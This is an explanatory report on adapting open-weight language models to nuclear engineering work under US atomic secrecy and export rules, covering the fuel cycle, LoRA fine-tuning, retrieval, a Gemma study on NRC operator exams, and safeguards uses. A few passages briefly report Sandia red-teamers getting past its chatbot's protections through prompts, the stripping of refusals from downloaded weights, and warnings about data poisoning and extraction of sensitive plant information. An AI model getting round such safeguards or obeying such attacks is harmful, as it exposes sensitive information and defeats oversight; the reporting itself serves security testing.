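# Fine-tuning open AI models for nuclear engineering under United States atomic secrecy and export law

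## Why does nuclear work want its own AI models, and where does it come near weapons knowledge?

Nuclear engineers design and run reactors and the plants that make, handle and store their fuel. They read and write a great many documents, including safety analyses, operating procedures, licence applications, inspection records and input files for simulation codes. Large language models, AI systems that learn from vast collections of text and then answer questions or write text and code, suit much of this work. But general-purpose models learn mainly from public material, and much of what nuclear engineers use never leaves the company or laboratory that wrote it. This has created interest in taking a model that anyone can download and training it further on nuclear documents.

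The US Atomic Energy Act, first passed in 1946, is unusual in making certain nuclear knowledge secret because of its subject. Separate rules govern who abroad may receive much of the rest. Reactors and weapons use the same fission physics and the same few materials, so an engineer doing ordinary civilian work can come close to secret knowledge without looking for it. How close depends on the stage of the fuel cycle and on the job.

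### The fuel cycle and its two uses

The fuel cycle is the series of industrial steps that turn uranium ore into reactor fuel and then manage the used fuel. Weapons programmes use it to obtain either plutonium, which reactors create, or uranium with a high share of the isotope uranium-235. United States law classes both as special nuclear material. The term covers any uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235, so it also includes ordinary reactor fuel.

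Uranium mills ship uranium as a powder called yellowcake. Enrichment plants work on gas, so a conversion plant first turns the powder into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when warmed. Inspectors keep account of this gas because it can feed a secret enrichment plant as well as a civilian one.

Enrichment is the step that worries governments most. Natural uranium contains less than one percent uranium-235; most power reactors need a few percent, and weapons need far more. The same kind of machine, today usually a gas centrifuge, can produce both. Most of the effort goes into the early stages of enrichment, so a state with a stock of reactor-grade uranium has already done much of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Some newer reactor designs use fuel enriched to just below 20 percent, the level at which international inspectors start to class uranium as highly enriched, and this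 fuel needs even less further enrichment for use in weapons.

Fuel fabrication comes next. A plant presses the uranium into ceramic pellets, loads them into metal tubes and bundles the tubes into assemblies. For ordinary power-reactor fuel this is the least troubling step, since nobody can make a nuclear explosive from low-enriched uranium without enriching it further. The step is more troubling at plants that make fuel from plutonium, or from highly enriched uranium for some research and naval reactors, because their workers handle the material that a weapon needs and have skills that also apply to weapons work.

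Inside a reactor, uranium-235 splits and releases heat, while some of the far more common uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and ends up as plutonium. Every uranium-fueled reactor makes some plutonium, whatever its owner intends, though how the operator runs the reactor affects how suitable that plutonium is for a weapon. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

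Radiation from used nuclear fuel keeps people away from the plutonium inside it. Reprocessing removes that barrier by dissolving the fuel and chemically separating the plutonium and leftover uranium. A power company can put both into new fuel, but a weapons programme can also use the plutonium. The standard method came from the American weapons programme, and civilian plants adopted it later.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that inspects civilian nuclear material worldwide, treats two of these steps, enrichment and reprocessing, as the sensitive ones. Its *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, the summary of a January 2025 workshop, names both and warns that AI may be used in them.

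A language model can contain knowledge but not uranium, and reactor and weapons knowledge overlap in slightly different places than the materials do. The same equations describe how neutrons travel through a reactor core and a warhead. Reactor engineers around the world rely on MCNP, a simulation code from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Most of this shared physics has been in textbooks for decades. The sensitive knowledge concerns particular applications, designs and production know-how, and someone training a model may not always see where it begins.

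### Open weights, fine-tuning, adapters and retrieval

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the answers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on a private machine and change them. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies, and anyone who has one can try to remove its protections, such as refusals of dangerous requests.

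Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples, such as several thousand questions and answers about reactor systems. Each example slightly changes the model's weights, and the model picks up the field's vocabulary, its style and some of its facts. What the model learns is spread across the weights, so an engineer cannot simply look up one fact and delete it.

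Adapters make the process much cheaper. The engineer freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added ones. In the best-known method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, the change to a large table of weights W takes the form of a product of two thin tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. They fit in a small file that a user can share separately from the base model, which will matter when determining exactly what someone has shared under the law. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (2025) is an example of research on adapters in nuclear engineering.

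Retrieval software searches a document collection for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input, without changing the model's weights. The answer can cite its sources, and the owner can remove a document from the system by deleting it from the collection. Experts at the IAEA workshop leaned towards retrieval for this sort of work because fine-tuning takes many resources and needs regular updates. Adapters have reduced the resources needed, but the need for updates remains. Many projects can combine the two methods, using fine-tuning to teach the model the language of the field and retrieval to supply the facts.

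Nuclear organizations host their own models mostly because the questions their engineers ask can reveal sensitive information. An engineer who asks for help with a plant modification has to describe the plant, and the description may contain a reactor vendor's trade secrets, security arrangements or export-controlled technology. Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three United States nuclear weapons laboratories, faced this problem early. Its *SandiaAI chat* describes how the laboratory set up a separate copy of ChatGPT in its own section of Microsoft's cloud, so that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI sees the questions or the replies. Employees could then ask about sensitive unclassified matters. The service opened in May 2024, after 27 working days of development and six months of testing, and more than 10,000 people have used it. The laboratory's security team also tried to get past the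 model's protections through prompts, found a few ways to do so and reported them to Microsoft.

Sandia managed this with a closed model, so privacy alone does not require open weights. But open weights let a utility or laboratory run the model on a machine with no outside connection, which a closed model's vendor may not offer. The organization can also alter the weights as it likes, or keep one version unchanged for years, which helps if it has to show a regulator how a result was produced. In return, it has to buy the hardware and watch for misuse itself instead of leaving that to the vendor.

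### The jobs, from the control room outwards

Operator training is the use furthest from weapons knowledge. A training assistant needs to know the plant's systems and procedures and how the reactor behaves when, for example, a pump fails. Some of this information is sensitive, but the concern is sabotage rather than weapons.

A company that wants to build a commercial power reactor in the United States normally needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The application runs to thousands of pages, and the NRC publishes much of what applicants send, so a developer can build a licensing assistant largely from public text. Atomic Canyon trained its search product on millions of pages of NRC documents, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Atomic Canyon inks AI deal with IAEA*, and in May 2024 it began a project with Oak Ridge National Laboratory to build an open-source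 model for the nuclear sector. In April 2026 the Department of Energy announced a demonstration in which a tool from another company, Everstar, generated one chapter of an NRC licence application.

On 1 May 2025, Oak Ridge gave fourteen teams of its own researchers a day to try ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other commercial models on fission and fusion problems. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models did well at summarising literature, spotting gaps in research and sketching how several simulation codes might work together. One team got predictions of material degradation that explained at least 90 percent of the variation in its data. But the biggest obstacle across the projects was that the models could not access or process in-house nuclear data. Teams that worked with MCNP,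 Oak Ridge's own SCALE code and similar restricted software could not get the models to produce working input files, however they phrased the request. The team that studied how to raise the output of a pressurised water reactor had the same problem with export-controlled software.

The models of spring 2025 wrote much weaker code than today's, and some of those failures would not recur. But better models would still lack manuals that the law keeps off the internet, so somebody has to supply them through retrieval or training. Almeldein and colleagues conclude that the field needs training sets made for nuclear work and secure AI infrastructure, including for classified data.

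Enrichment plant design comes much closer to weapons knowledge. The purpose may be entirely civilian, since reactor fuel has to be enriched, but the United States classifies important parts of the technology, and export rules cover much of the rest. An AI assistant trained only on public sources would lack details that plant designers need, but training it on the restricted material would make the model itself sensitive.

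The remaining jobs are safeguards inspection, export licensing review and nonproliferation analysis, which all exist to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In one respect they come closest to weapons knowledge, because the people who do them have to ask what a weapons effort would look like. Yet they often need less how-to detail than an enrichment engineer does. How close a job comes to weapons knowledge therefore depends on both the questions people ask and the detail in the answers.

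### AI in safeguards and nonproliferation

Writing as an IAEA safeguards evaluator, Madden defines safeguards in *Viewpoint* as technical measures to verify that nuclear material in peaceful activities does not go to weapons. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running, bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

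AI has got furthest with camera footage. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of review tools from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that use models able to handle images and text together. The software turns each picture into a list of numbers that captures its content, so a reviewer can type a description and find matching frames. The team tried the tools at a training exercise, running the object detection overnight and showing participants the results on the last day. The audience liked the text search, which is encouraging but doesn't show how many suspicious events such a tool would miss. In Europe, the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards* reports that one of the centre's own tools cut manual video review by 98 percent. That figure comes from the tool's developer and measures labour saved, not events missed.

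Such systems need to know fairly little that is secret. They need to recognise a transport cask, a crane or a person, and to tell routine movement from undeclared movement. The facility images may be confidential, but the knowledge needed is what an attentive warehouse guard would have. The same is largely true of Inspecta, a digital assistant with robotic abilities that Smartt, Elliott and colleagues are developing at Sandia to take over dull, dangerous or error-prone inspection tasks. They worked out its requirements in 2021 from IAEA documents and conversations with former inspectors, so its core knowledge is inspection procedure.

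The agency's plans extend further into the fuel cycle. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), which sets out where the agency wants outside help, describes an AI initiative called SGAi and a data platform, SGLake, meant to bring scattered safeguards records into one secure place. Its 17 top priorities include analytical tools that use machine learning, better safeguards at enrichment plants, checks on whether someone has removed part of a batch of spent fuel, and ways to determine the age of uranium and plutonium particles in environmental samples. The agency does not assign AI to each of these, but a model that did help would need to know how an enrichment plant normally runs and how misuse would show, or how spent fuel and plutonium change over time. Some of that knowledge is close to what someone trying to divert nuclear material would want.

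AI already helps the IAEA find and rank open-source information, but according to the agency's 2025 workshop, AI cannot replace analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. One reason for caution is that satellite imagery can be manipulated, a risk listed in *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, an Oak Ridge report.

A less publicized use is export licensing review. Companies that want to send nuclear equipment or know-how abroad apply to the government, and reviewers compare the request with lists of controlled items. The hard cases are goods with ordinary commercial descriptions, such as a valve or an alloy, that could also be used in an enrichment plant. A model that helps reviewers has to learn which items matter and why, and the same knowledge could help someone trying to build an enrichment plant decide what to buy.

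Nonproliferation analysts try to work out from scattered traces whether a country is building a weapon. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, a list of national research challenges, includes a plan for models that combine intelligence reports, satellite pictures, environmental measurements and open sources, detect anomalies, and give the analyst the evidence with a confidence score. The department expects the growth of civilian nuclear power to make the task harder, because more legitimate activity will produce more signals that could be either innocent or suspicious. It wants the tools to work across both classified and unclassified networks. Such a system needs information about the whole fuel cycle and at least some about what weapons development looks like from outside. It has the clearest need for classified material of all the uses discussed here.

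### Genesis Mission and Prometheus

That list comes from the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to speed up research with AI. The Department of Energy coordinates much of the work through its national laboratories. Several of the 26 challenges that the department published in February 2026 concern nuclear energy. Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) describes one for language models that process safety requirements and draft the analyses, and another for turning old paper reports, drawings and photographs into searchable data for use in simulations. The list has since grown to 33 challenges and includes the design of weapon components as well as civilian work.

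On 22 July 2026 the Department of Energy selected the first 278 Genesis Mission projects. The largest, at $60 million over three years, was for nuclear energy, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Idaho National Laboratory leads this project, called Prometheus. Its 32 partners include the Oak Ridge, Argonne and Sandia laboratories and the reactor companies X-energy, TerraPower and Oklo. Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026) puts industry's contribution at more than $200 million in shared costs and another $30 million in capital. The federal money depends on congressional appropriations, and the department noted that selection did not yet commit it to pay.

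According to the Department of Energy's page about the challenges, Prometheus is meant to use AI agents, models that carry out chains of tasks with software tools, to coordinate engineering, licensing, manufacturing and construction. The agents will run simulations on validated nuclear codes and draw on decades of curated research data. The project, which is only months old, aims to make design and licensing work ten times as fast and manufacturing three times as fast, to lay a foundation for the industry to halve reactor deployment times and operating costs.

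Two parts of the plan bear directly on the law. Besides reactors, Prometheus covers fuel fabrication and the management of legacy documents, some of which may date from years when civilian and military research shared laboratories and files. Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026) reports that other awards go to work on fuel supply, recycling and waste; recycling used fuel generally means some form of reprocessing. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the first-year portfolio had reached 297 projects in all fields by October.

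Only some of this demand will go to open-weight models. The teams get access to a federal platform with AI models from industry partners, and a national laboratory has secure computers and classification officers on site. A small reactor company or a university group has fewer of both, so a downloadable model is the obvious place to start.

### Four layers of law

Whoever collects documents to train such a model will meet four kinds of information, sometimes in the same archive:

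- Classified information is open only to people with a clearance and a need to know, and in this field it includes Restricted Data, the Atomic Energy Act's own category for nuclear secrets.
- Unclassified but controlled information, such as certain details of how a plant protects its nuclear material, needs no clearance, but its holders may not circulate it freely.
- Export-controlled technology is lawful to use and discuss among Americans at home, while sharing it with foreigners may require federal permission, for much unclassified nuclear know-how under the Department of Energy rule known as Part 810.
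- Public information, from physics textbooks to most of the NRC's published files, is free for anyone to read and, as far as nuclear law is concerned, generally free to train on.

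## How are open models adapted to nuclear engineering, and how well does it work?

Most published attempts to adapt a language model to nuclear work have used only public information. The most thorough attempt so far also has the clearest measure of success, an examination that the NRC wrote for people. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) describes this attempt to bring Gemma 4 up to the standard of a trainee reactor operator. Gemma 4 is an open-weight Google model with 31 billion parameters that can read text and images.

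Anyone who works the controls of a US power reactor needs an NRC licence. Until 2021, part of the test was the Generic Fundamentals Examination, 50 multiple-choice questions on plant components, reactor theory and thermodynamics. It had separate versions for pressurised and boiling water reactors, the two types that US power companies run. The pass mark was 80 percent, and the NRC did not round scores up. The team tested Gemma on all 14 papers from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021, seven for each reactor type. The public copies omit three deleted questions, leaving 697 questions.

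### Making the training set

The NRC took most of the exam from two question banks that it publishes, which together contain 4,289 questions. Training Gemma on the complete banks would have exposed it to many of the exam answers in advance, so the researchers compared every bank question with the exam papers, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and removed the 711 that matched.

The question banks include correct answers but no explanations. For each remaining question, the team sent the text, any diagram, the correct answer and three passages from public handbooks to Gemini 3 Flash, a closed Google model, and asked it to explain step by step why the answer is right. One request failed, so the team trained Gemma on 3,577 explanations, or rationales. Training a weaker model (the student) on the output of a stronger one (the teacher) is called distillation.

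The finished system runs on a single workstation with no network connection, which suits a utility that cannot send plant documents outside. But its training data came from an outside service run by Google. This disclosed nothing confidential, because the questions and handbooks were public. A utility that trained a system this way on its own operating procedures would have to send them to Google, if the rules allowed it, or run an open-weight teacher model on its own machines.

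### Fine-tuning and retrieval

The team used low-rank adaptation, which adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, to each large table of weights W. In practice engineers also scale that product:

W′ = W + (α / r) BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α controls how strongly the adapter changes the model. Hwang and colleagues set r to 16 and α to 32, so they doubled the product before adding it. An adapter for one table has r × (rows + columns) weights, so rank 16 needs twice as many as rank 8, or 0.8 percent of a table with 4,096 rows and columns. The saving is smaller in small models. A table with 768 rows and columns has 589,824 weights, and an adapter of rank 16 for it has

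16 × (768 + 768) = 24,576

or 4.2 percent as many.

During training, Gemma saw a question and predicted the rationale one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The loss, the number that training tries to bring down, is

L = −Σ log P(yₜ | X, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where X is the question and yₜ is the t-th token of the rationale. If the model gives the right token a probability of one half, the penalty for that token is 0.69; if it gives one percent, the penalty is 4.6. The tokens of the question do not count towards the loss, so the model practises explaining answers and not writing exam questions. The team went through the training set three times and left the part of Gemma that reads images unchanged.

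Afterwards they merged the adapter into the model by calculating W′ and storing it in place of W. The result is an ordinary model of 31 billion parameters, about 62 gigabytes at two bytes each, rather than a small file that a user adds to Gemma. Anyone who shared it would be sharing both the base model and the nuclear training.

For retrieval, the team used seven volumes of the Department of Energy's Fundamentals Handbooks, which the NRC recommends to candidates. They cut up the text in two ways, once into pieces of 1,000 characters that overlap by 200, and once along the section headings. A search method called BM25 ranks the pieces by the words they share with the question, and rare words count for more. A word that occurs in n of N pieces has the weight

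ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

With 1,000 pieces, a word found in ten of them has a weight of about 4.6, and a word found in 900 has a weight of about 0.1. The software puts the four best pieces into the model's input ahead of the question.

The researchers also tried retrieval-augmented fine-tuning, or RAFT. In this variant the training examples already contain retrieved passages, so the model practises using them.

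### Results on the fourteen papers

Before training, Gemma answered 51.94 percent of the questions correctly and passed none of the papers. The best version answered 79.77 percent correctly and passed eight.

| Model | Retrieval | Correct answers | Papers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 51.94% | 0 of 14 |
| Original | Fixed-length pieces | 62.27% | 0 of 14 |
| Original | Whole sections | 64.56% | 0 of 14 |
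| Fine-tuned | None | 75.61% | 4 of 14 |
| Fine-tuned | Fixed-length pieces | 79.77% | 8 of 14 |
| Fine-tuned | Whole sections | 77.62% | 5 of 14 |
| RAFT | Fixed-length pieces | 77.47% | 5 of 14 |
| RAFT | Whole sections | 75.47% | 4 of 14 |

Fine-tuning alone added 23.7 percentage points, while retrieval of fixed-length pieces alone added 10.3. Together they added only 27.8, probably because the question banks and the handbooks cover much of the same material. The better way to split the handbooks also changed after fine-tuning. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the original model needed a full explanation of a topic, whereas the fine-tuned one needed only a missing fact. An engineer who has tuned a retrieval system for the original model should therefore test it again after fine-tuning.

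RAFT scored 2.2 to 2.3 points below ordinary fine-tuning with the same retrieval. The researchers' preferred explanation is a flaw in their training set. Gemini wrote its rationales from passages found by one search method, but the RAFT examples showed Gemma passages found by another, so Gemma may have learned to state facts that its passages did not contain. They did not test this explanation. They also trained each version only once, and they acknowledge that chance differences between runs could account for gaps of two or three points. The result is a good reason to try ordinary fine-tuning first, but it does not show that RAFT is worse in general.

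The best version's score has a 95 percent confidence interval of 76.6 to 82.6 percent, so its true score could be above or below the pass mark. Someone with an 80 percent chance of answering each question correctly would pass about 58 percent of 50-question exam papers, which is close to the observed eight passes in 14. The researchers do not claim that their system passes the exam, and they note that nobody would call a person with this record reliably qualified.

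The original Gemma model's scores make it harder to tell what the model learned from fine-tuning. It answered 71 percent of the questions with diagrams correctly but only 47 percent of the text-only questions, although plain text should be easier for a language model. Fine-tuning without retrieval raised the text-only score to 78 percent and lowered the diagram score to 65 percent. The researchers point out that the two groups contain different questions, but they don't explain why the original model did so poorly on the text-only ones. If something in the set-up lowered its text-only score, part of the gain may have come from fixing that problem rather than from learning about reactors.

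Overlap between training and exam questions may also weaken the result. The NRC made five questions in each exam paper by modifying questions from the banks, which exact matching cannot catch. The team found 93 exam questions that might closely resemble a training question and recalculated without them. The score barely changed, to 79.80 percent, and the number of passes rose to nine. This is reassuring, but the check covered only exam questions with no exact copy in the banks. For the rest, the team had removed the exact copies from the training set, but similar questions may have remained.

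The exam covers only general knowledge. A real candidate also has to pass a written exam about a particular plant and an operating test. The general exam doesn't test emergency procedures or judgement under pressure, and the scoring doesn't check whether the explanation behind a correct answer makes sense. On the 2015 exam for boiling water reactors, the best version scored 11.3 points below its average for that reactor type, while the original model scored only 3.7 points below its own. The training questions probably covered some topics poorly, and a user would have had no warning of the gap. Because the best version still gets about one question in five wrong, Hwang and colleagues recommend it only as an assistant to a licensed operator, who can check its sources and makes the decisions.

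### Smaller models

A year earlier, in July 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* described a much smaller experiment on boiling water reactors. The base model, Gemma 3 1B, had one billion parameters, and the adapter had rank 8. Here, too, the training data came from an outside service, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wrote 1,304 question-and-answer pairs from public documents of the NRC, the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body based in Paris. The experiment used four-fifths of the pairs for training and the rest for testing.

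The study scored answers with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 1 of how many short word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer. Fine-tuning raised the average from 0.027 to 0.150. But answers also shrank from 71 words to 23, and unmatched words lower the score, so some of the gain probably comes from brevity. BLEU also doesn't measure whether an answer is true. Some of the original model's mistakes were obvious without a score, such as expanding BWR (boiling water reactor) as "Bushel-Wall Reactor".

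The study mainly aimed to find where the model stores its new knowledge. It compared the activity of neurons, the model's basic computing units, in one layer before and after training. Switching off the six neurons that had changed most lowered the score from 0.150 to 0.139, which the study interprets as evidence that the six work together as a circuit. But the drop is less than a tenth of what training had added, so most of the adapter's effect must lie outside those neurons. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to remove a particular piece of nuclear knowledge from a model's weights.

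Engineers at Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian utility with several nuclear reactors, trained a language model from scratch instead of adapting an existing one. *Towards Secure and Private Language Models for Nuclear Power Plants* (Anwar, de Costa and colleagues, June 2025) reports that they trained it on one open-access textbook about CANDU, the Canadian reactor type. They chose this approach for confidentiality, because a company that trains a small model on a single graphics processor controls every step.

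After 20 passes through the book, the model produced nuclear terms and names, such as the Darlington power station, but its text usually became incoherent after a few words. One textbook is far too little text to learn English from, let alone reactor physics. Anwar and colleagues now suggest training a small pretrained model further on nuclear text. An open-weight model run on the company's own machine would offer the same confidentiality and could already write English.

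A very small model can do well at a narrow task if it is trained on enough examples. *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, December 2025) describes a language model with 360 million parameters trained to move control rods, which absorb neutrons to regulate a reactor's power. Given the current and desired power, the model outputs six numbers that set the position, timing and speed of two groups of rods. The open-source simulator KOMODO generated the training examples and then carried out the model's commands in 2,000 new cases. The final power came within 5 percent of the target in 36.9 percent of cases with 1,000 training examples, 83.9 percent with 10,000, and 97.4 percent with 100,000.

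The researchers trained the model in two stages. It first learned what valid commands look like, without any power figures, and then learned through low-rank adaptation which command produces which change in power. When they skipped the first stage, the success rate was 0.3 percent. Gemma's adapter worked without such preparation, presumably because Gemma already had a good deal of physics knowledge and the exam required answers in ordinary sentences. An adapter may not be enough when both the subject and the format are new to the model.

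The model moved only one group of rods far more often than its training examples did, which Lee and colleagues see as a sign of independent strategy. But the version trained on 1,000 examples had the same habit and failed in most cases, so the habit alone does not show that the model had learned what works reliably. A simple conventional controller with six settings reached 75.8 percent, and the researchers say they have not yet compared the model with the strongest conventional methods. Every case also started from the same rod positions and needed only one command, with no faulty sensors or abnormal conditions. The researchers present the model as a possible component of a larger system with independent checks, and the evidence does not support a stronger claim.

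### What size can do without nuclear training

None of these studies compares its adapted model with a much larger one without special training. *NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, June 2026), a benchmark from Los Alamos, gives some idea of how the larger model might do. It tests nine general-purpose models on 1,239 questions, all from one published textbook. Of these, 750 are true-or-false or yes-or-no questions, 206 ask for a number and 283 ask for a few words. Experts wrote some of the questions, the numerical ones come from the textbook's exercises, and a language model, Llama 3 70B, generated the rest. A numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 15 percent of the right value. Another language model judges the short written answers.

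| Model | Weights | All questions | Numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | Open | 79.2% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 78.9% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 78.4% | 66.5% |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | Open | 78.4% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 72.5% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Open | 70.9% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Open | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | Closed | 60.4% | 58.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Open | 35.5% | 3.1% |

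Yuchi and colleagues stress the considerable performance gap between frontier models and smaller open-weight ones. An open model from OpenAI came first, so open weights are not the cause of the gap. The two weakest open models are small, with seven and eight billion parameters, and they are also older.

The test probably exaggerates the gap. Mistral 7B got 38 percent of the true-or-false questions right, which is worse than chance, so it must often have failed to answer in the required form. The instructions also told the models to give a number without showing any working, which handicaps older models more than those that reason privately before they reply. The four best models all scored about 80 percent on the true-or-false questions, which suggests that faulty or ambiguous questions may be limiting their scores and that the small differences between them mean little.

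Gemma's exam score of 79.77 percent comes from a different test, so it isn't comparable with these figures. But the benchmark does suggest that a utility with enough hardware could start more easily by trying a large open model with retrieval before training anything. That model could also replace Gemini as the teacher, which would keep the whole process in-house.

### Where frontier models fell short

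The commercial models in Oak Ridge's one-day trial of May 2025 also did best on tasks that needed only public knowledge. Almeldein and colleagues report that one team asked ChatGPT which experiments were still missing on corrosion in sodium-cooled and molten-salt reactors, and it produced a plausible list and a $12.2 million research programme. Another team asked which medical isotopes the laboratory's research reactor could make, and the models assembled a largely correct answer from scattered public sources.

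The models did worse on details. No team got code that was ready to use, and several found wrong values or citations. The models also missed recent studies behind paywalls. One model outlined a sensible-looking way to turn laser scans of a building into a geometry for the simulation code MCNP, but the team had already rejected that approach because it fails on data outside the public domain.

The team that studied a power increase at a pressurised water reactor learned the most about adaptation. It still had trouble using ChatGPT with export-controlled codes after giving the model user manuals and sample input files, so supplying the right documents, as retrieval does, was not enough for this task in 2025. The team proposed software that checks each input file so that the model can correct its errors, as well as secure training on the export-controlled codes. Today's models are much better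 at repeated testing and correction, so a repeat of the trial might show less need for special training. Another team deliberately avoided export-controlled subjects and asked about OpenMC, an open-source code.

### The dispute over licensing

In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) object to almost any use of generative AI in nuclear licensing. They quote the companies' case for it before criticising it. Microsoft has called licensing the biggest single bottleneck for new nuclear projects. Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships and wants reactors on them, expects a model that has analysed past licensing data to help engineers draft documents more quickly, which people would still review and refine. Westinghouse, the reactor manufacturer, offers a model called bertha that it trained on its proprietary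 data. The strongest case for these tools is the modest claim that a model can search old applications and write a first draft while the engineers remain responsible.

Guerra and Khlaaf answer that a company writes a safety analysis for licensing to find out what could go wrong at its plant and how to control it, not for the sake of the document. People who leave the writing to a model may never gain that understanding. They say review would not make up for this, because people tend to trust what a computer gives them, and errors are hard to spot in fluent text that looks correct. Careful checking might even take longer than writing the document. They also cite a literature review by two NASA researchers, who found no good evidence that language models can produce sound safety arguments. The researchers doubted that fine-tuning would help, because text that resembles old arguments will not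 reveal new ways an argument could be wrong.

*Fission for Algorithms* cites some dated evidence, including a 2024 test in which GPT-4o and Claude answered fewer than half of the short factual questions correctly, and an early 2025 trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19 percent slower. Models have improved greatly since, and neither study involved licensing documents. Guerra and Khlaaf also compare the low test scores with the 95 to 99 percent reliability expected of nuclear systems. That comparison is weak because a licensing draft is reviewed before anyone relies on it.

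The argument about understanding does not depend on these figures. It may become stronger as models improve, because reviewers who rarely find a mistake have less reason to look closely. The companies promise speed in their statements but give no measurements of it. A fair test would compare teams working on similar applications with and without a model, counting the hours they spent and the errors that remained after review.

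Using open weights addresses only part of the security objection. Guerra and Khlaaf warn that attackers could extract sensitive plant or fuel-cycle information from a commercial model, or corrupt it by planting false training data. A utility that runs a model on its own machines no longer has to trust an outside provider with its documents, but it still cannot trace everything that went into the model. Hwang and colleagues count it as an advantage that an auditor could inspect their system's weights, handbook index and the training examples they added in one place. But the auditor could not inspect the far larger collection of text on which Google trained Gemma.

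### What the projects needed

None of the published adaptations needed restricted knowledge. The exam project used NRC questions and Department of Energy handbooks, and the boiling-water-reactor study used public reports. The rod-control model learned from an open-source simulator. Anwar and colleagues state that their textbook contained no sensitive or export-controlled data. Westinghouse's bertha used proprietary rather than public documents, but proprietary documents are not necessarily classified or export-controlled.

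However, published research is a poor guide to what the whole field needs. Researchers usually publish projects whose data they can freely describe, and they tend to choose tasks that need only public text, such as exams and textbook problems. When Oak Ridge's researchers tried the models on their own daily work, the obstacles that Almeldein and colleagues describe were mostly export-controlled codes, unavailable datasets and paywalled papers.

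## What is Restricted Data, and can a private person create it?

The handbooks and exam questions used to train Gemma on reactors explain how enriched uranium produces energy. Read literally, the Atomic Energy Act makes all information of that kind Restricted Data, and people may circulate it freely only because the government later declassified it. The Act's definition applies regardless of who produced the information, so on its face a private person with no connection to the government can create Restricted Data. It is much less certain that the government could enforce this against someone who objected. Only one such dispute has reached a court, and it ended before the appeals court could rule.

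### The definition

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the Act describe Restricted Data as "all data concerning" any of these subjects:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material
- the use of special nuclear material to produce energy

The only exception is for data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

The weapons part of the definition is broad. An atomic weapon is any device that uses atomic energy and whose main purpose is to be a weapon, a prototype or a test device. Atomic energy includes the energy from any nuclear transformation, so hydrogen bombs, which rely partly on fusion, are atomic weapons too. A missile that carries a warhead doesn't count as part of the weapon if the two can be separated. "Design" covers drawings and specifications, the information in them, and the research data behind that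 information. Research includes theoretical analysis, so a page of calculations can fall within the definition even if nobody plans to build anything.

To "produce" special nuclear material means to make or refine it, separate it from other substances, or create more of it. Read literally, that covers reactors and reprocessing plants as well as enrichment. The energy part of the Restricted Data definition covers any reactor that runs on enriched uranium. The definition therefore includes almost everything in the fuel cycle after uranium mining and milling. Those two steps are excluded because the Act treats natural uranium separately, as "source material".

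The definition doesn't mention harm, ownership or secrecy stamps. Most other US government secrets depend on an executive order, which requires an official to decide to classify them. According to Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), that order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. Restricted Data needs neither a link to the government nor an official's decision. It is secret from the moment it exists, or "born classified", as Quist puts it in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*. Secrecy News gives the example of a citizen who thinks of a weapon design and scribbles it on a napkin, which the government could in theory claim.

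### From near-total secrecy to open reactor science

Secrecy about fission began with physicists. In 1940, before the United States had a bomb project, Leo Szilard and others withheld several of their own papers, and a scientific committee then began reviewing fission papers before publication. The wartime Manhattan Project put the whole field under military control.

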